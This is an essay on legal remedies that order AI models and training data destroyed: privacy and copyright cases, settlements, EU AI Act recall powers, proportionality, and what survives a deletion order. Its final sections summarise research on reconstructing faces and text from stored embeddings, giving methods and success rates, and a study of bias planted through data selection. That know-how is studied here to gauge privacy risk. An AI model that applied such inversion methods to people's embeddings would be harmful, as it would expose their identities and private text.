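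The opinion only describes what national authorities may do. In the best-known European cases about unlawfully collected face images, those authorities did not go as far as ordering a model erased.

### What the Clearview orders covered

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos from websites and social media and computed an embedding, or face vector, for each face. Police officers upload a picture, and the service returns matching photos.

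In October 2021 Australia's privacy commissioner told Clearview to stop collecting images and vectors of people in Australia and destroy those it had. Italy, the United Kingdom, France and Greece issued similar orders in 2022, and the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. The orders covered photos and the vectors computed from them, either expressly or as part of a person's data. None named the neural network that turns a photo into a vector. A company that deleted every Australian face could therefore keep the network and recognize Australians again just by recopying their photos.

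Even these narrower orders were hard to carry out. Clearview's chief executive replied to the French regulator that the company could not pick out French residents' data to delete, because nobody can tell from a photo on the internet whether the person in it lives in France. In May 2023 France imposed a further €5.2 million penalty on Clearview for failing to comply. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and argued that European law did not apply to it. In Britain, a tribunal agreed in 2023 that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

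### The US power to destroy infringing copies

US copyright law allowed courts to order the destruction of pirated goods long before anyone trained a neural network. Under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, a judge may, as part of a final judgment, order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of the copyright owner's rights, and of the plates, molds, master tapes and other articles used to reproduce them.

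The *Times* relied on this section when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It alleged that OpenAI had trained on millions of its articles, and asked the court to destroy all GPT models, other language models and training sets that incorporate its work. The legal scholar Roberts (2026) describes this in *Disgorgement & Destruction* as an effort to "disgorge and destroy" OpenAI. According to The Conversation's *Could a court really order the destruction of ChatGPT?*, nobody had used copyright law to destroy an AI model before. The article predicted that a court eventually would, but that this case was more likely to end in a settlement.

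A dataset of copied articles plainly contains copies, but the weights of a model trained on it are harder to classify. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. A plaintiff can argue that if a model outputs an article almost word for word, the article must be fixed in the weights, and the computer running the model is the machine used to reproduce it. Developers answer that the weights record statistical patterns drawn from billions of documents, and that producing an occasional near-verbatim passage does not make them an archive of those documents.

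The US Copyright Office took a position between these in a May 2025 report, concluding that weights may count as a copy of a work where the model has memorized substantial protected expression from it. On this view, a model could be an infringing copy of a few hundred widely quoted articles but not of the rest of its training data.

A plaintiff might also compare the weights to a mold, an article that produces infringing copies even if it isn't one itself. But the plaintiff would have to prove that the model produces such copies, so this argument wouldn't help an author whose book was in the training data but is never reproduced in the model's output.

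### Munich and London disagree about weights

Two European courts have ruled differently on whether a model's weights can be copies of copyrighted works. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics by nine German writers and that this counted as reproducing the lyrics. A week earlier, London's High Court had rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photos. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the rulings as direct opposites.

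The English and German courts worked from different facts, so their rulings are not quite opposites. The English judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained the photos, while the Munich court found that OpenAI's did contain the lyrics. A model that memorized nothing could satisfy both courts. Either ruling may change on appeal. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has appealed in Germany. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on a point she called "novel and important".

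The Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The plaintiff was GEMA, the society that licenses music for composers and songwriters in Germany. GEMA's staff had typed in the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", without describing the tunes. The model sometimes returned recognizable versions of the originals. The staff needed four identical requests to get a convincing "Mambo No. 5" and 176 to get "Atemlos durch die Nacht".

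Suno argued that its weights were too small to store even one percent of the training data. The court replied that GEMA was claiming only six songs, and that models tend to memorize works that appear many times in the training data, as hits do. The court also reasoned that lyrics constrain the rhythm of a melody but do not determine its notes, so if the output reproduced the tune, the tune must have come from the model. Conventus Law explains that the judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy of a recording even though it discards much of it.

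This reasoning is persuasive for a song that the model reproduces after four tries. With 176 tries, it would have been worth asking how often a model not trained on the song would produce something similar by chance, but the court refused to appoint an expert.

The Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) is the closest a court has come to ordering a model's destruction. It forbids Suno to copy the six songs for training in the United States, to store them in the weights of a model in Germany, or to offer such a model to the German public. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Under German case law, a company forbidden to keep something in place must also remove it, so Suno would have to take the affected weights off servers in Germany.

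But Suno could comply and keep its model. The ban on storage applies only in Germany, and the court applied US law to the training without deciding whether the weights are copies under that law. Suno could keep the files in the United States and stop offering the two versions at issue to German users. It could also buy a license, which GEMA was willing to sell, or train a model that does not memorize the songs.

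GEMA asked the court for injunctions, information and damages. German copyright law also lets owners demand the destruction of unlawful copies, unless that would be disproportionate, but GEMA didn't ask for this. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the model should be destroyed, even though it had found six songs inside it.

The judgment is not final, but GEMA can enforce the injunctions in the meantime if it posts €150,000 in security for each. Conventus Law notes that it is still unclear whether the ban extends to later versions of Suno and whether an American court would enforce it.

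### What US copyright plaintiffs have obtained

No US court has granted the *Times*'s demand. Because section 503(b) allows destruction only with a final judgment, the newspaper has to win the whole case first. In December 2025, two years after it sued, the parties were still fighting over evidence.

One of those fights concerned two collections of books, known as Books 1 and Books 2, that OpenAI had deleted in 2022. Authors suing in the same court wanted to know why, and a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had waived the confidentiality of some of its lawyers' advice about the deletion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Deletion Is Not Infringement* (2025) objects that deleting a copy can hardly infringe copyright, when destruction is what copyright owners usually ask for. That is true, but a company that deletes a dataset and keeps the models trained on it also removes the best evidence of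 what went into them. A plaintiff who wants a model destroyed needs the data preserved first, as evidence. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later narrowed the order. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) concludes that companies in this position should set disputed data apart instead of destroying it.

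To settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion. According to the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, it also agreed to destroy, within thirty days of final judgment, the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, a defense that permits some copying without a license, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. The settlement was still awaiting a judge's final approval in May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions reported.

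The settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy any model. This follows from the ruling, in which the judge found fault with the library but not with the training. The company also agreed to certify that it had never used data from the pirated libraries in a commercially released model, according to IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*. Because the certificate covers only released models, an internal research model or an early checkpoint could have been trained on the pirated files without making it false.

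Judges have also been reluctant to intervene early. In March 2025, a federal judge in California denied music publishers a temporary injunction against Anthropic over its use of song lyrics in training. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* treats the ruling as a sign that such relief is hard to get. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will be more likely to obtain filters on a model's output or orders to preserve evidence than a ban on training.

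The strongest ruling for copyright owners so far came in autumn 2026 in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had trained a legal search tool on material that included headnotes, short summaries of court decisions that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this training was infringement and not fair use, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

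The ruling did not order anything destroyed. The appeal came partway through the case and concerned only whether copyright protected the headnotes and whether Ross's use was fair, which left remedies to the trial court. Ross had closed its service in early 2021, so an order against its model would take nothing off the market. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case. The ruling will help plaintiffs show that training can infringe, but it offers little guidance to a judge deciding whether to order the destruction of a working language model.

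### Texas against Meta, and the Garcia case

Plaintiffs have also sought destruction outside copyright law. In February 2022 Texas sued Meta for capturing millions of residents' faces through Facebook's photo-tagging feature without the consent state law requires. The state sought penalties and the destruction of what Meta had built from the faces.

By then Meta had announced it was closing the feature and deleting the face templates of more than a billion people. But it kept DeepFace, the model that produced the templates, as *The New York Times* reported in November 2021. The suit could therefore have tested whether a court would order the model destroyed too. Instead, Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion over five years without admitting wrongdoing, and the terms Texas announced did not include destroying a model. The payment was far larger than any in the FTC's deletion cases, and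 Texas may reasonably have preferred it to litigating over an algorithm that Meta no longer used on Facebook.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to one of its characters and killed himself. She asked for damages, filters on harmful output, limits on the use of children's data in training, and algorithmic disgorgement. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product under product-liability law. The case would have tested Christina Lee's comparison with product recalls, but in January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, and no judge ruled on disgorgement.

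### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines the powers of withdrawal and recall separately. Withdrawing an AI system means stopping it from reaching the market, while recalling one means getting it back from the businesses and others already using it, taking it out of service, or disabling it.

A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers would achieve both withdrawal and recall by switching off access in the EU. If customers have downloaded the model, a withdrawal stops further downloads, while a recall would also have to reach the copies on their machines. A provider that has published its weights for anyone to download has no practical way to reach those copies. Neither a withdrawal nor a recall requires the provider to delete its own copy.

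National authorities use these powers over AI systems, the finished products people use. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules, it can give the company at most fifteen working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models that many of these products run on. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

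Both sets of powers have applied since August 2, 2026. Regulators have less to enforce than the Act's drafters planned, because the EU has postponed many of the requirements for high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, lets national authorities require a company to destroy a dangerous product or "otherwise" make it inoperable. The Act's own definitions do not go as far as destruction, and the Commission's list of measures for general-purpose models includes no similar measure. A national authority using the 2019 regulation on an AI system would have to decide whether the "product" includes the weights or only the application built around them. If the company offered to make the system inoperable instead, it could keep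 the weights.

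## Deciding whether destruction fits the wrong

Judges and regulators who can order a model destroyed mostly have to decide for themselves when to do so. Wilf-Townsend points out that in the United States no statute, regulation or court ruling sets out when deletion is appropriate. A judge in a copyright case would apply the general test for permanent injunctions, considering whether money could make up for the plaintiff's injury, how the hardships to each side compare, and where the public interest lies. European privacy regulators must keep the measure proportionate, and under either test careful people could reach different conclusions about the same model.

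Most of the disagreement is about five questions, which are best taken in order because an early answer can settle the matter. At what stage of the model's development or use did the wrong occur? Who has the gains from it? What would exist if nobody had broken the law? Who else depends on the model? Would a lesser remedy be enough?

### Where the wrong occurred

A company can break the law when it gathers data, trains a model, or uses the finished model. Destruction fits best when unlawful data went into the training, because the model retains the benefit of that data. Even then, the company may not have to destroy the whole model. If a hospital supplier buys a lawful language model and fine-tunes it on stolen patient records, the records have affected only the fine-tuned version, and the supplier can go back to the model it bought.

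Destroying a model because of how a company made it may do nothing for people harmed by how the company used it. This is Christina Lee's first objection to the remedy, and the Rite Aid order is an example. The order's ban on face recognition, not its deletion clause, protected shoppers from false matches. A defender of the clause could argue that Rite Aid should not keep photos it gathered while running an unlawful program. That is a good reason to delete the photos, but it has little to do with false accusations.

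Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* that copyright infringement is complete the moment a developer copies a work without permission, so nothing done to the model later can undo the wrong. Even if engineers could one day alter a trained model until its outputs were statistically identical to those of a model never trained on the work, they write, the developer would still be liable, just as a thief who returns stolen property has still committed theft.

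This argument assumes that training on a work without permission infringes copyright, which US courts have not settled. The comparison with theft also shows only that the developer owes something, and Utsunomiya and colleagues accept that later fixes may reduce the damages. But a destruction order is an injunction, which judges normally use to stop ongoing harm. To justify one, a plaintiff has to show that the model prolongs the wrong, perhaps by exposing people's data or by letting the company keep profiting.

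### Who holds the gain

The best argument for destruction is that lawbreakers should not keep their profits. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and two co-authors called this premise "simple" in a 2021 article that Wilf-Townsend quotes. Rohit Chopra had applied it in 2019, when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. He objected that Google would pay the fine but keep the value that the illegally collected data had added to YouTube's prediction algorithm.

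Utsunomiya and colleagues divide the gain from taking data unlawfully into two parts. The company avoids the cost of buying or producing the data lawfully, and it reaches the market sooner. If a regulator makes it delete only the data, the company keeps both benefits because it has already saved the money and launched the product. A company that expects nothing worse will find it cheaper to take data than to license it, even if it is sure to be caught.

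In their 2024 article *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters argue that the threat of deletion helps to offset an advantage technology companies have over regulators, which is that they know far more about their models than any agency does. The threat also gives companies a reason to keep track of where their data come from. If a regulator first had to prove what each dataset contributed, it would need records that only the company has, and a company that expected good records to hurt its case might keep bad ones.

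The head-start argument supports something less than permanent destruction, though. If unlawful data brought a model to market six months early, a six-month ban on selling it would cancel the lead. The argument justifies permanent destruction only if the company could never have built the model lawfully, or if nobody can tell how long the lead was.

Sometimes the company that broke the law isn't the one that benefits from the model. One firm may gather the data, a second train a model on them, a third fine-tune it and a fourth put it to use. Lee argues, according to Margot Kaminski's review for Jotwell, that destruction may therefore have little effect on the wrongdoer. Rite Aid had switched off its system in 2020, so a deletion clause in 2024 took away nothing it was using. Any lasting benefit from the shoppers' photos would have gone to its vendors. OkCupid gave its users' photos to Clarifai,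 so if a destruction order had applied only to the dating site, there would probably have been no model to destroy.

Supporters of the remedy can reply that the order should then extend to whoever received the data, as Rite Aid's did through the letters to its vendors. But those letters weren't binding, so a regulator who wants the model destroyed has to bring a case against whoever holds it. If a company only sold the data, the regulator should seek the money it was paid.

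### What would exist without the wrong

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item is enough to have a model destroyed. Under this rule, he writes, OpenAI could lose its main products for misusing one 500-word blog post. He also calculates that Shakespeare's complete works contain about 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 0.000009 percent of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. Trained without them, GPT-4 would write worse sonnets but could still translate a contract or fix a program.

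He accepts that the FTC's orders so far may have been proportionate. Much of the value of Cambridge Analytica's algorithms and Everalbum's face recognition probably came from the data at issue. But he worries that a court might apply the same wording to a huge general-purpose model.

Disgorgement, the source of the name "algorithmic disgorgement", takes only the profit that came from the wrong. Roberts discusses *Snepp v. United States*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about a former CIA officer who published a memoir without submitting it to the agency for clearance. The Court let the government take his royalties but said the remedy reached only money attributable to the breach. It gave no method for separating that money from whatever he might have earned rightfully. Roberts sees the same problem in AI models that mix unlawful and lawful learning.

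Utsunomiya and colleagues would object to counting words, because a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality material, such as professional journalism and edited books. Wilf-Townsend agrees that quality matters as well as quantity. He therefore wants a judge to begin by estimating what the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the judge should then consider how blameworthy the company was, how the hardships compare, how deletion would affect the public and whether a milder order would work.

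Kaminski objects in Jotwell that Wilf-Townsend's proposal brings back the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. The proposal still works in the easy cases, because nobody needs an exact figure to see that one novel contributes little to GPT-4's value, or that Cambridge Analytica's algorithms would have been worth little without the Facebook data. The cases in between are harder, especially when a company has fine-tuned a large lawful model on a small unlawful dataset. In those cases, the uncertainty should count against a company that failed to keep the records that would have resolved it. Otherwise, as Hutson and Winters argue, the company would profit from its own secrecy.

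### A hypothetical example

In a hypothetical case with assumed figures, a company spends $100 million training a language model on one trillion words. Of these, 100 million (0.01 percent) come from 1,000 technical manuals that the company unlawfully copied from a publisher's paid website. The company sells the model as a general office assistant and expects to earn $300 million from it after running costs.

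What the company should lose depends on what would have existed if it had obeyed the law.

- **No model.** The remedy is destruction. The company would train a replacement without the manuals, which would cost it another $100 million, plus whatever it failed to earn in the meantime.
- **The same model without the manuals.** Suppose that model would have earned $299 million, because a few customers do ask about machinery. The manuals then added $1 million, and the company should pay that. This is already more than thirty times what their share of the words would suggest.
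- **The same model with a license.** If the publisher would have charged $2,000 a manual, the company should pay $2 million.

A company that meant to obey the law would have chosen the cheapest lawful option, which here was to leave the manuals out, because they were worth about $1 million to it and the publisher would have charged $2 million for a license. The company therefore gained about $1 million by breaking the law, and destruction would cost it at least a hundred times as much. A judge might still prefer the $2 million license fee, so that companies can't take what they want and later pay only what it turned out to be worth to them.

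Lee's third objection is that people who call for destruction tend to assume the first of these baselines, "no model", when others are possible. It was the wrong baseline for Rite Aid. If the chain had behaved properly, its vendors' face recognition would still have existed, and Rite Aid would have either tested it and trained its staff or not used it.

In a variation of this case, the company's customers are airlines, which pay for the model because it can answer questions about engine repair that only these manuals cover. Without the manuals, the model would earn $60 million instead of $300 million. The training cost and the manuals' share of the training text stay the same.

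| If the company had obeyed the law | Loss when the manuals add little | Loss when the manuals add most of the value |
|---|---|---|
| No model | At least $100 million | $300 million |
| Same model without the manuals | $1 million | $240 million |
| Same model with a license | $2 million | Perhaps $120 million, if the publisher would sell |

The "no model" baseline is now realistic. If the publisher had refused to license its manuals, a law-abiding company would not have trained this model, because nobody would spend $100 million to train a model that would earn $60 million. Destruction would take away $300 million of earnings, while the unlawful profit after training costs was $200 million. That is still too much, at one and a half times that profit, compared with a hundred times in the first version of the case. If the publisher would have sold a license for $120 million, the company could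 have made a lawful profit, and the fee is the better measure of what it gained.

So the answer turns on what the data contributed, and 0.01 percent of the words tells a judge very little about that.

### Deterrence, intent and small claims that add up

A remedy that only takes back the gain may not deter anyone, because regulators don't catch every offender. If a company expects to be caught one time in ten, the penalty must be at least ten times its gain to remove the financial incentive to break the law. Wilf-Townsend accepts this reasoning but points out that the penalty should be a multiple of the gain or the harm, and the value of the whole model may be unrelated to either. In the first version of the example, destroying the model would be the right deterrent only if the company had about a 1 percent chance of being caught. A figure that low is not absurd for a developer that keeps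 its training data secret, but a judge would need some evidence for it.

The developer's intent matters too. When someone builds partly on a neighbor's land, courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about the boundary. They are much harder on builders who knew. Wilf-Townsend would apply the same approach to models. A developer that bought a dataset in good faith, from a supplier who vouched for it, should normally keep its model. Repeated and knowing violations could justify deletion even when the unlawful data supplied only a modest part of the model's value. He mentions Amazon, which according to the FTC discovered several times over the years that it was failing to delete location data that Alexa users had asked it to delete, and each time left the problem unfixed.

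A "no bad bytes" rule would also change settlements. In the first version of the example, the publisher has a claim worth $1 million or $2 million. If the publisher could have the model destroyed, the company would pay almost anything up to $100 million to prevent it. Other owners of small parts of the dataset could then make the same threat. Wilf-Townsend fears that this would lead to extortion, and that private plaintiffs would have less reason than a public agency to hold back.

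But considering each owner's claim separately can unfairly favor the company. If ten thousand owners each supplied 0.01 percent of the data, together they supplied all of it. If each sues alone, a judge may find every claim too small to justify altering or destroying the model, and the company will keep a model it built entirely from other people's work. Wilf-Townsend raises this problem in a footnote and suggests that owners sue as a group. The problem deserves more attention, because his proportionality test protects developers most in cases about large language models, where the owners are also most numerous and scattered.

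### Who else depends on the model

Lee's fourth objection is that destroying a large model can harm people who did nothing wrong. Other businesses build products on the model, and their customers may never have heard of the company that trained it. In a passage that Jotwell quotes, Lee accepts that destruction could still be justified if the offense was egregious or the potential harm great, but thinks that "in many instances, this will not be the case."

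Rite Aid's own system served only its stores, so few outsiders would have missed it. But if a vendor had used the shoppers' photos to improve a product for other retailers, it would have received a letter instructing it to delete a model they all relied on. Whether that would have been a loss to the public depends on how well the product worked, which neither the order nor the letters required anyone to find out.

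Destroying a model can also protect people outside the lawsuit, for example if the model reveals their private addresses. Wilf-Townsend would have the judge consider both the outsiders who would benefit from destruction and those it would harm, along with any scientific or medical value the model has.

Jeremy Straub went further in a 2023 essay for Lawfare, arguing that destruction punishes society by throwing away useful data and technical progress. He proposed that the offender instead release the wrongfully obtained data to the public, so that the offender would lose its advantage and everyone else would benefit. This might work for some commercial data, but in a privacy case it would make the harm worse. Everalbum's users objected to one company using their photos, and publishing the photos would have made them available to every other company too.

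If a model becomes safe from destruction once enough businesses rely on it, a company that has broken the law has a strong incentive to sign up customers before anyone notices. A judge can avoid rewarding that strategy by giving customers time to switch suppliers and making the company cover the cost, instead of letting it keep the model permanently.

Destroying a model may accomplish very little once its weights have been published. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order for Meta to delete its Llama model would not affect the millions of copies other people hold. He thinks this could count against deletion, since it wouldn't end the harm, but also against the company, which made the harm worse by spreading the model.

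### Whether a lesser remedy would do

Judges are supposed to order only what is needed to cure the harm, so they should order destruction only if it does something that matters in the case better than the alternatives would.

| Remedy | Does it take away the gain? | Does it stop continuing harm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Yes, and often far more | Yes, if no copies or derivatives survive | Wipes out lawful value too |
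| Payment of profits | Yes, if someone can estimate them | No | The company keeps using the model |
| License | It recovers the price the company avoided | No, but the owner receives payment for it | Does little for people who never wanted to sell |
| Ban on use | Only while the ban lasts | Yes, for the banned use | The company keeps the weights |
| Retraining by a deadline | Partly, through the cost of retraining | Yes, once the new model replaces the old | The old model can help build the new one |
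| Supervised access | Only if the supervisor stops the company from earning from it | For the uses the supervisor refuses | Needs long and expert oversight |

**Payment of profits** comes closest to the principle that Slaughter and Chopra invoked, and it can be easier to calculate than damages. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (2024) that what social media platforms earn from harmful recommendations is much easier to identify and measure than the harm to any one user. The same will often be true of a company that sells a model. But since *AMG*, this remedy is often unavailable to the FTC, the agency that has done the most to destroy models. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion survived *AMG* because it isn't a payment and concerns future use of the model, but this defense fits poorly with his own test, which starts from what the company gained.

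**A license** suits owners who were willing to sell. Wilf-Townsend suggests that a court could charge the company each time its model produces something too close to a protected work, which would give the company a reason to reduce such outputs by whatever method works best. Someone would have to decide how close is too close, which is hard when a text matches 80 percent of the original. A license would also do little for a parent who never wanted a child's weight records in a training set.

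**A ban on use** is the natural remedy when the use did the harm, as with Rite Aid. A short ban could also cancel a company's head start. Filters on a model's output and further fine-tuning are milder versions. They can prevent many harmful outputs, but determined users may find ways around them, and they don't take away what the company gained.

**Retraining by a deadline** lets customers keep the service while the company builds a clean replacement. Utsunomiya and colleagues propose that developers save checkpoints often enough to resume training, with clean data, from one saved before the unlawful data entered. If the manuals in the example had entered only in the last tenth of training, resuming this way might cost about $10 million instead of $100 million. The order would also have to specify whether engineers may use the old model to build the new one, which the Everalbum order did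 not.

**Supervised access** means that the company may run the model only for approved purposes, monitored by someone the court trusts. It would suit a model with real medical value, or one that the parties still need as evidence. For an ordinary commercial product, supervision would be expensive and would mostly let the company keep what it took.

Wilf-Townsend concedes that destruction can be easier to administer than most of these alternatives. A judge who orders filters or supervision may have to rule on disputes between engineers for years.

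In the office-assistant case, a license fee would be enough, plus a multiple of that fee if the company acted knowingly. In the airline case, the judge could order destruction after giving the airlines a few months to find another supplier. The publisher and the company might then strike a deal. As Wilf-Townsend points out, a private owner who wins a destruction order can sell the right to enforce it, so a valuable model will survive if the company is willing to pay enough. A regulator can't properly sell its orders, and it doesn't know what price the millions of people whose photos went into a model would accept. It therefore has more reason than a private plaintiff to be sure that destruction is worth the loss before ordering it.

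## What survives in datasets, embeddings and distilled models

Suppose the face-recognition company in the running example complies with a destruction order and erases its model's weights and every checkpoint. It may still have photo collections that the old model sorted, a database of embeddings, a smaller model distilled from the old one, and code that its engineers know how to run. These preserve different parts of what the company destroyed, so they defeat different purposes of the order.

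### Datasets that the old model labeled, filtered or wrote

Before erasing the model, the company bought ten million licensed photos that came without names. Its engineers used the model to group the photos that seemed to show the same person. The groups contain no app user's face, but sorting the photos by hand would have taken months, and the model could do it only because the company had trained it on users' photos.

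The company can delete the users' photos and the old weights and still train a new model on the licensed photos and the labels the old model gave them. The new model will also learn the old one's mistakes. If the old model often confused sisters, it will have put some sisters in the same group, and the new model will learn to treat them as one person.

Filtering is harder to notice. Suppose the engineers used the old model only to throw out photos that it couldn't match with confidence. The photos they kept are unchanged, so the old model's influence lies only in which photos are missing. If the old model did badly on faces in dim light, the collection will have few of them, and a new model will probably do badly on them too.

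Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, studied logit-linear selection, a version of this in language models in which a model's scores determine which existing examples go into a training set. A model trained on the selected examples can acquire a hidden bias even though nobody rewrote them. The bias tended to be stronger under training methods that limit how far a model can change, although one might have expected those limits to weaken it.

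A deleted language model can also leave behind a lot of text it generated, such as chat logs, summaries and practice questions with answers. If the model had memorized someone's address, that text may contain the address word for word. Even without memorized passages, the text records how the model answered thousands of questions, and another model can learn from those answers.

Derived datasets mainly defeat the aim of taking away what the company gained. They do less damage to the privacy of the people whose photos trained the model, because a label the model gave to a stranger's photo reveals nothing about those people. The exception is a dataset that contains text the model memorized from its training data. If the order was meant to stop harmful errors, a dataset that passes on the same errors defeats that purpose too.

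A dataset labeled by an old model is difficult to clean. An engineer can remove one user's photo, but the labels don't show which users' photos led the model to produce them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for models: a developer can remove a particular item from the data before training, but can't target a pattern that a trained model has learned across many items. The practical choice is usually to keep the labels or discard them all and pay for new ones.

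### Why an embedding can identify someone after the photo is gone

A face-recognition system declares a match when the embedding of a new photo is close enough to a stored one. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which the two lists of numbers point:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so the answer always falls between −1 and 1.

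A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the stored embedding is (0.60, 0.80, 0.00). A new photo of the same person gives (0.64, 0.75, 0.17), and a photo of someone else gives (0.80, −0.10, 0.59). Their similarities to the stored embedding are 0.98 and 0.40. If the company counts anything above 0.7 as a match, it recognizes the first person and rejects the second.

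A company can match new photos against stored embeddings without the original photos, but it needs a network that computes embeddings in the same way as the old one. Two networks trained separately usually produce embeddings that can't be compared, so erasing the network under a destruction order makes the stored embeddings harder to use, though not useless.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, reconstructed faces from embeddings by training a small network to convert one recognition system's embeddings into the kind that an existing image generator accepts. They tested this on 1,000 photos of people who were not in the training data and ran the reconstructed faces through four other recognition systems.

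For two ordinary recognition systems, the four testers accepted an average of 77 and 84 percent of the reconstructed faces as the original person. Without the conversion step, they accepted only 6 to 8 percent. Systems designed to protect privacy were little better, at 68 to 84 percent. Results varied widely between testers. For one ordinary system, one tester accepted 99 percent of the faces and another accepted 66 percent. The testers were set to let through about one stranger in a hundred. A bank would use a stricter setting, and fewer reconstructions would pass.

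To train the converter, Han and colleagues had to run photos through the system that produced the embeddings. If a company has destroyed that system, an attacker needs a surviving copy of it or a set of photos saved with their embeddings. Destroying the model therefore gives people some protection even when their embeddings survive, as long as the company also deletes the photos.

Keeping embeddings mainly defeats the privacy purpose of a deletion order, since the person remains identifiable. Embeddings also have commercial value. A security firm that has enrolled 50,000 faces for its clients would lose much of its service if it had to photograph everyone again.

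### Recovering text from embeddings

Companies also compute embeddings of documents so that a search tool or chatbot can find passages about a topic even when the wording differs. Many store the embeddings in a separate database, sometimes run by another company, assuming that nobody can read them.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed that much of a text can be recovered from its embedding. Their program, Vec2Text, generates a candidate text from the embedding, computes the candidate's own embedding, and revises the candidate to bring the two embeddings closer. They trained it on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens, or about two dozen words.

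None of the program's first guesses was exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates kept at each round, it recovered 92 percent of the passages word for word. Longer passages were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, the program recovered 61 percent of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8 percent of passages averaging 81 tokens.

The team also tested Vec2Text on short extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. It reproduced only 26 percent of the extracts exactly but got 89 percent of the full names right. The second figure matters more for a privacy order, because a garbled note with the right name still exposes the patient. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings protected them well against this attack and barely affected search, but a company has to add it before the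 embeddings leak.

A November 2026 follow-up by Elaasar and Lopes, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested newer commercial models. They retrained Vec2Text and ran it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. It recovered 47.4 percent of health-related prompts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6 percent from a Mistral model, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. For general instructions, the rates were 24.5 and 18.5 percent.

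The health prompts were requests to a chatbot rather than medical records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and did not count how often it recovered names. Their experiments show that newer embedding models are still vulnerable to these attacks, but the results don't reliably indicate how much of a hospital's database someone could read.

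These attackers could all use the embedding model as often as they liked. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require training a separate program for each embedding model, but it also sends guesses to the model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compared several such methods and found that every one needed either access to the model or some texts paired with their embeddings. An attacker might have neither after a destruction order.

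Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a way around this. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. They trained it on about a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts, so the program never had two embeddings of the same passage to compare. It learned from three requirements instead:

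- Translated embeddings should be hard to tell from the target model's own.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return the original.
- Passages that were close together before translation should stay close.

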